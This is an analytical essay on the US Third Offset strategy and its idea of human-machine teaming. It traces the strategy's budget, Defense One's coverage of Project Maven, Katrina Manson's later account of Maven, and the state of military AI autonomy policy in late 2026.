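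Even a perfect count of existing weapons could not have refuted Work's plan, because he was proposing to change what the Pentagon bought next. The designs of weapons in service in 2016 were years or decades old. Work had complained at the Reagan Library of an "artificial intelligence (AI) bias" in the defense community toward replacing people, and Roff's data, if anything, supported his complaint.

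Weapons in development are a better test, and Roff said the trend toward replacement was stronger among them, especially in drones. Defense One pointed to three experimental stealth aircraft: the French-led nEUROn, the British Taranis and the American X-47B. Such aircraft have to get past air defenses into places where the enemy will probably cut their communications. A drone that can't reach its human partner must act alone or give up the mission. All three projects were older than Work's speech, so they aren't evidence of whether the Pentagon followed his advice. But they were designed for the kind of war he had in mind, and the reason for making them autonomous would also apply to the weapons he wanted.

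### Decisions too fast for people

The same Defense One article suggested, as Work had that March, that American restraint might not last if the fastest machines win. William Roper, who ran the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, had compared this future to stock markets where computers do the trading. "What happens when that goes to warfare?" he asked at a Defense One event. Scharre took up the comparison in Foreign Policy (2018). Trading programs have caused "flash crashes" within minutes, and regulators respond by halting trading when prices move too quickly. Scharre warned of a "flash war" because nobody can halt a battle that way.

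Work had told the Reagan Library audience that his exception for missile defense also covered cyber attack, electronic attack and attacks on satellites. That is a lot to exempt from the centaur model, because missiles and jamming were much of what made China dangerous to American forces.

For other cases, Work said machines would make the human commander faster. According to *Restoring the Asymmetry* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told an Air Force audience in 2016 that the aim was to enhance and accelerate human control. That works only until the person becomes the slowest part of the system. Andrew Massie, writing for Air University the same year, thought that "we have to trust machines" to get the full benefit of autonomy. Work later listed "machine-machine combat teaming" alongside human-machine teaming in the chapter *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*.

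The best reply to the speed problem is that the person can decide earlier. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* places control in high-stakes systems mainly "at the moment of design". Some weapons in development let operators set the types of target and a "kill box" in advance, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Work borrowed an example from Paul Kaminski, the stealth pioneer, in which a pilot leads four drones and assigns their tasks by turning knobs. One setting makes a drone scan a sector and launch if it gets no "identification friend or foe" signal, the coded reply that military aircraft use to recognize their own side.

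This would be fast enough for combat, but an airliner doesn't send that coded reply either, so the pilot's instruction, taken literally, would cover a planeload of civilians the pilot never saw. Deciding early is safer where almost everything likely to appear is enemy equipment. Sparrow and Henschke note that in some engagements every enemy submarine, tank or fighter is a lawful target, and that existing AI can tell them from civilian objects.

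In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode cites reports that Ukraine has already used loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, without human approval in the final stage of the attack.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Even when people have time to think, they may not use it. Roff and Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, argued in a 2016 briefing for diplomats that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer says so, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't exercising control in any real sense. Work had said he wanted commanders who treat the machine's advice as options, which assumes they will keep questioning it.

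Defense One took up that assumption a decade later. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a reported analysis by Tucker, argued that the Pentagon's rush to adopt chatbots might damage the judgment of the people using them. It drew on three pieces of research:

- Wharton researchers found that users spent less and less time checking a chatbot's answers. According to Defense One, people relied on its judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".
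- Princeton researchers found that a popular chatbot's default manner made people more confident "but bringing them no closer to the truth."
- A paper that Defense One credited to the Air Force Research Laboratory warned that these tools make users' thinking more alike. Morteza Dehghani, one of its authors, worried that analysts would stop using the hunches that catch rare exceptions.

Tucker reported no tests on soldiers or military software, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to them. Officers have training and responsibilities that ordinary chatbot users lack, but they may also be under more pressure. A former senior military official told Tucker that about two weeks into a conflict, commanders run out of prepared targets and start demanding new ones. The official, who was anonymous but well placed, speculated that safeguards for users may not have "been put in place" because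 of the hurry. An official at Anthropic, the AI company, said it had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company learned only afterward that planners had used its tools for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela.

There is little direct evidence from the military. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, yet its effect on human thinking and decisions is "unexplored". An article in War Room (2026), an Army War College journal, argues that American ideas of human oversight rest on unrealistic assumptions about how people behave around advanced AI. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, proposes judging military AI by how well it fits the thinking of the whole human-machine team, rather than by the model's reliability alone. That seems the right thing to measure,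 but nobody can yet point to results showing that the human-machine teams Work advocates perform better in command than humans or machines alone.

Directive 3000.09, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update, deals with weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it doesn't extend to software that analyzes intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They blame a "flawed presumption" that such software preserves human judgment because a person makes the final choice. Its recommendations can be hard to check in the time available. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, wants states to consider whether these systems need separate international talks. The directive's safeguards cover the weapons in what Work called combat teaming, but they largely don't cover collaboration, the part he presented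 as keeping people in charge.

### Would a working centaur give America a lasting lead?

Human-machine teams could work well and still fail as an offset if rivals can build them too. Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, made this argument in *Man, the Machine, and War*, which War on the Rocks published soon after Work's speech. Elkus did not object to pairing people with machines. He thought full automation was out of the question because replacing people often creates new problems. He traced the centaur back to the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who proposed "man–computer symbiosis" in 1960 and used the planning of a battle as one of his examples.

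Elkus doubted that the idea would convince rivals that opposing the United States is not worthwhile, as a competitive strategy must. Rivals could draw on the same commercial AI and might respond in kind. The Pentagon also had to prove that it could absorb the change. Officers and programmers would need to put existing doctrine and practice into a form that a machine could use, and the people working with the machine would have to learn how it worked. Elkus feared that the "human" side of the team would be neglected in the process.

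Scharre answered the copying problem by arguing that software is easy to copy but good people, training, doctrine and experimentation are not. This is the most persuasive version of Work's claim, and Kasparov's remark about process supports it. But the players with the better process in 2005 were two amateurs with ordinary computers, which should worry the side that starts out ahead. Scharre also acknowledged the obstacle at home, a bureaucracy that "takes good ideas and turns them into these bloated Death Stars."

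Hasik also doubted that the United States could keep a lead in AI, and asked "who is offsetting whom". If smart weapons spread to everyone, they would do the most harm to the side with the most concentrated targets. In the Pacific that would be the Americans, with their crowded bases and large carriers, so AI could offset American strengths. Hasik compared this to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made all other battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and so gave Germany some hope of catching up.

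Hasik admitted that the second offset had also bet on immature technology and succeeded. He objected to betting on a field where the United States had no clear way to stay ahead, when it already led in stealth. He also suggested a distant blockade of China's sea trade, which would need no breakthrough and would make geography an advantage rather than an obstacle. But a blockade works slowly, and it would do little for Taiwan if Chinese troops had already landed there.

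## What did the Third Offset lead to, and how did Defense One follow it?

The budget request for 2017, published in February 2016, gave outsiders their first chance to see how much the Pentagon would spend on Work's plan. A senior official told Defense News (2016) that the request included $3.6 billion for the Third Offset in 2017 and $18 billion over five years. The 2017 figure was about 5 percent of that year's $71.8 billion for research and development. The official also divided up most of the five-year total:

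| Purpose | Planned over five years |
|---|---|
| Defeating defenses that keep US forces at a distance | $3 billion |
| Submarines and undersea systems | $3 billion |
| Human-machine collaboration and teaming | $3 billion |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | $1.7 billion |
| Guided munitions | $0.5 billion |
| Wargames, operational concepts and demonstrations | $0.5 billion |

The pairing that Work had called "the big idea" therefore got a sixth of the money, the same share as submarines. Spread evenly over five years, its $3 billion comes to $600 million a year, or less than 1 percent of the research and development request.

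### Why the total was hard to trace

The categories in the table add up to only $11.7 billion because more than $6 billion of the Third Offset work was classified, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. Some of the classified money may also have gone to teaming.

A bigger difficulty was that the Pentagon didn't budget by strategy. Defense News first put Third Offset funding at $35 million, then corrected the story when an official explained that this covered only science and technology. Ambrose (2016), in *FY 2017 Budget Request*, found that the request explicitly identified only that $35 million as Third Offset money. "There is not a tag in our budget system," said Mike McCord, the Pentagon's comptroller. The $18 billion figure therefore depended on the Pentagon's judgment about which other programs counted.

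Analysts differed on what counted as part of the Third Offset. Shawn Brimley, Work's co-author on the 2014 robotics paper, and his CNAS colleague Loren DeJonge Schulman complained in War on the Rocks' *Sustaining the Third Offset Strategy in the Next Administration* that people were lumping every high-tech weapon into the strategy. Their own list of Third Offset investments nevertheless included a longer version of an existing submarine, with 40 missile tubes instead of 12. Katherine Blakeley, a budget analyst, counted only the few categories she considered central to the strategy. In CSBA's *DoD Is Setting up the Third Offset for the Next President*, she put the spending at about $1 billion a year at the time and $12 billion to $15 billion over five years.

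In his CNAS speech, Work had given the same range for tests of his five building blocks in 2017 alone, though he may have been quoting a five-year figure for the whole effort. Either way, the public breakdown included only $500 million over five years for wargames, concepts and demonstrations.

The $18 billion is therefore a poor measure of how much the Pentagon believed in human-machine teaming. Extra missile tubes might help in a war with China, but they don't pair people with machines in a new way.

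### Project Maven in Defense One

Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone video, is easier to trace than the budget. According to Gentile and colleagues, it was one of three demonstration projects that Work placed under his Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel. The other two dealt with North Korean missiles and space operations.

The idea for Project Maven came from Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon. Kraus (2026) describes how it won approval in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Work asked for a demonstration, and a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Work approved the project in April 2017. Grant told Manea that the Pentagon's AI projects until then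 had mostly been "hobby projects" and that Work wanted something whose value troops could understand.

A month later Defense One interviewed Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, whom Work had put in charge. Government Executive, a sister site, also ran the article, as *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission*. Shanahan said that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on "mundane, administrative tasks" related to watching video. They usually typed what they saw into a spreadsheet by hand. About 60 percent of the footage showed nothing useful because the aircraft was still flying to or from the place of interest, and clouds could spoil more of it. Shanahan wanted algorithms to find and label the footage with activity, a job that then took teams of three.

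Work had planned three phases of 90 days each. The team would first acquire algorithms for labeling data, then acquire the necessary hardware and software, and finally put the technology into existing intelligence projects. Shanahan wanted it in the field by the end of the year. The team had no budget line and needed Congress to approve a transfer of $70 million. The Center for Public Integrity later gave about the same figure for Maven's cost in 2017.

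This was a modest form of human-machine collaboration as Work defined it, in which the computer would sort the footage and the analyst would decide what it meant. But Defense One quoted only Shanahan, who supplied all the figures about analysts' work and said that analysts were "excited".

In December Defense One reported that Maven had reached the battlefield. Its sister site, Government Executive, also carried the article, as *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). At an undisclosed location in the Middle East, the software had helped analysts identify people, cars and types of building in video from a ScanEagle, a small drone. It was right about 60 percent of the time after a few days and about 80 percent just over a week into the trial.

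Defense One reported that the team of 12 had revised the algorithm six times in about eight days. They had trained it on thousands of hours of old footage from the Middle East, but the new location looked different. Shanahan said differences such as extra scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals could cause errors. Analysts corrected its mistakes, which helped it learn. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then displayed each object's position on a map. "What we're setting the stage for is a future of human-machine teaming," Shanahan said.

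The accuracy figures describe the algorithm alone, so they don't show that teaming worked. A test of teaming would have compared analysts using Maven with analysts working without it. It is also unclear what "correctly" meant. If the score counted only the labels the software produced, it would leave out anything the software missed.

Neither article mentioned the Third Offset, although Maven was one of the strategy's demonstration projects.

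### What Manson found

Manson's account of the first deployment is much less flattering. As Kraus summarizes it, the team met Work's deadline by sending Maven to Somalia, where special operations troops found it useless and disconnected it. Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet." With help from a contractor, the operators later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

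This is hard to square with Defense One's report. Somalia is in Africa, but Defense One placed the deployment in the Middle East. CNAS's *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (2017) did too, though it was discussing the Pentagon's announcement, so it is weak confirmation. There may have been two trials close together, since a May 2018 report cited by Gentile and colleagues had Maven working in both regions. The accuracy figures could come from different months or measure different things. Manson conducted hundreds of interviews and had years of hindsight, so her account probably deserves more weight on whether the operators found the software useful. Defense One could have asked the operators in 2017 but relied on the general running the project.

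The person in the bushes is the best evidence for human-machine teaming in Maven's early history. The machine spotted something people had missed, and people had to reject its many false detections. But this is one anecdote, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happened.

In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson also describes a wider aim than sorting video. She says the project grew from an idea that was narrow "in public at least". Cukor wanted a digital map of the battlefield on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. Google was supposed to build this map. After Google left the project, Cukor took the idea to Palantir, a data analysis company, whose version became the Maven Smart System.

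In May 2017, Defense One reported that Shanahan had listed "targeting" among possible later uses. Its December article didn't mention targeting, but it described software that labeled an object and a second program that located it on a map. Together, these programs supply much of what someone needs to aim a weapon. Defense One presented them only as a way to improve awareness and save analysts' time.

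In 2018, after the articles appeared, Google employees protested the company's Maven contract, which Google let expire in 2019. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to help send the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, as many as 267 in a day. At first the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks, so the Americans gathered more data and had companies retrain them overnight. Manson reports that Maven also supported the 2026 campaign against Iran, in which US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but she doesn't say how many of those targets came from Maven.

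A person still approves the targets, but that role may be shrinking. One officer described to Manson how it felt to agree with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps during its early support for Ukraine, told her that "all this stuff will become automated."

Shanahan had also hinted at more independence when he told Defense One in December 2017 that he eventually wanted the algorithms on the drones themselves, partly in case they lost communication with the United States. According to Manson, onboard target recognition has not been successful so far. The Pentagon adapted Maven's algorithms to look for Chinese destroyers, but they recognized one only sometimes.

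### The end of the name

In March 2017, while Work was still in office, Defense One published *What Will Replace the Third Offset*, a commentary on what should come next. Its writers were at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that had held a conference on the strategy the previous October. Hunter, Coll and Hicks summarized the think tank's discussions of the subject in *Assessing the Third Offset Strategy*.

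The Defense One commentary treated the Third Offset as the latest in a long line of Pentagon innovation campaigns and expected the Trump administration to rename it. The authors didn't mind, provided the new team learned four lessons:

- Describe the military problem clearly. Under the "transformation" campaign of the early 2000s, Pentagon bosses told their staff to "sprinkle some transformation" on anything they wanted funded.
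- Don't let one problem crowd out the others. The Third Offset and two of its predecessors had seemed to neglect ground forces because of an unstated focus on China.
- Pay for more than equipment. New concepts, organizations and large exercises had a much harder time getting money.
- Build on American strengths, above all alliances, as well as fixing weaknesses.

The budget supports the third point, since less than 3 percent of the $18 billion was openly set aside for wargames, concepts and demonstrations. But the piece mentioned neither AI nor human-machine teaming. It assessed the Third Offset as a way to organize innovation, and Defense One's readers would not have learned from it whether the strategy's central idea was any good.

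In December 2017, Foreign Policy reported that officials had scarcely used the term "Third Offset" since Trump took office. One officer compared it to "a picture of your old girlfriend on the wall", which you don't keep once you're married. Todd Harrison, an analyst at CSIS, thought the thrust of the strategy was "absolutely right" but doubted it would have the same priority under Mattis. Peter Singer, who writes about military technology, saw "no vision for modernization" in its place. Work, who had left office five months earlier, objected to plans for a bigger army, navy and air force because he thought buying more of the same forces would do little to change who won. Defense One reported Maven's first use that same month, so the Pentagon was dropping the name just as one of the projects behind it got going.

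Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, succeeded Work as deputy secretary. He is not the General Shanahan who ran Maven. According to Gentile and colleagues, he chaired Work's panel only once, for a briefing on Maven, and the panel last met in mid-2018.

They conclude that the Third Offset, during its short life, produced no set of capabilities that offset Chinese and Russian strength. But they count it a success in changing the Pentagon's thinking, because the 2018 National Defense Strategy (NDS) adopted many of its main ideas. The strategy named competition between states as the chief concern, ahead of terrorism, listed AI and autonomy among the important technologies, and accepted that private companies were behind much of the innovation. Elbridge Colby, a senior strategy official at the time, said the department "could not have had the NDS without the Third Offset."

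This evidence, too, comes largely from participants, and the RAND researchers concede they can't show a direct link. Other people were already worried about China. More importantly, the researchers trace Work's view of the threat and his interest in AI and autonomy into the 2018 strategy, but not human-machine teaming. Hasik wrote, also in 2018, that the offsetting qualities of those two technologies "are not obvious".

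### Where things stand in late 2026

Maven has lasted longest. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, who holds Work's old job, made the Maven Smart System a formal program of record, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. This lends some support to the case for teaming, because the system was built to help people with intelligence and targeting. But more money is going to uncrewed forces. The Pentagon asked for roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, three times what it had planned to spend on the entire Third Offset over five years.

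The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, and required yearly reviews to keep the policy current with AI. An update could tighten or loosen human control, so the memorandum by itself favors neither teaming nor autonomy.

CSIS wants the new version to define an autonomous weapon as any "agent" able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. That would partly close the gap that leaves targeting software outside the directive. The proposal is less clear about a system whose operator clicks "accept" on each target. The definition seems to exclude it, but CSIS also wants to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. CSIS also urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, in training and exercises.

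The planned Autonomous Warfare Command points more clearly toward autonomy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, comparing cheap drones to the longbows with which an outnumbered English army beat the French at Agincourt in 1415. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo of 30 November that calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress still has to authorize the command. Its mission statement calls for quickly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" that are cheaper than the weapons they face. That resembles Work's hope of overcoming an enemy's numbers with technology, but the statement doesn't mention pairing people with machines. Uncrewed systems can still have human operators, so the command might practice a good deal of combat teaming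 anyway.

Grant believes that the war in Ukraine "has validated what [Work] foresaw about autonomy". Grant told Manea that some Ukrainian units now send ground robots instead of people on resupply missions. This supports Work's argument for sending a robot through the door first, but it is weak evidence about autonomy because a robot carrying supplies can be remote-controlled.

His account of attack drones is more relevant. A pilot watches the video, spots a target and taps it on a screen. An algorithm then locks on and steers the drone for the rest of the flight, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. This division of labor between person and machine is close to what Work promised.

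Ukraine's drones also still need many people. CSIS counts three to six for a typical strike by one drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. It reports that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The crews are there largely because the software can't yet replace them, whereas Work believes a person and a machine fight better together. Grant himself expects software to "supersede the skills of a pilot."
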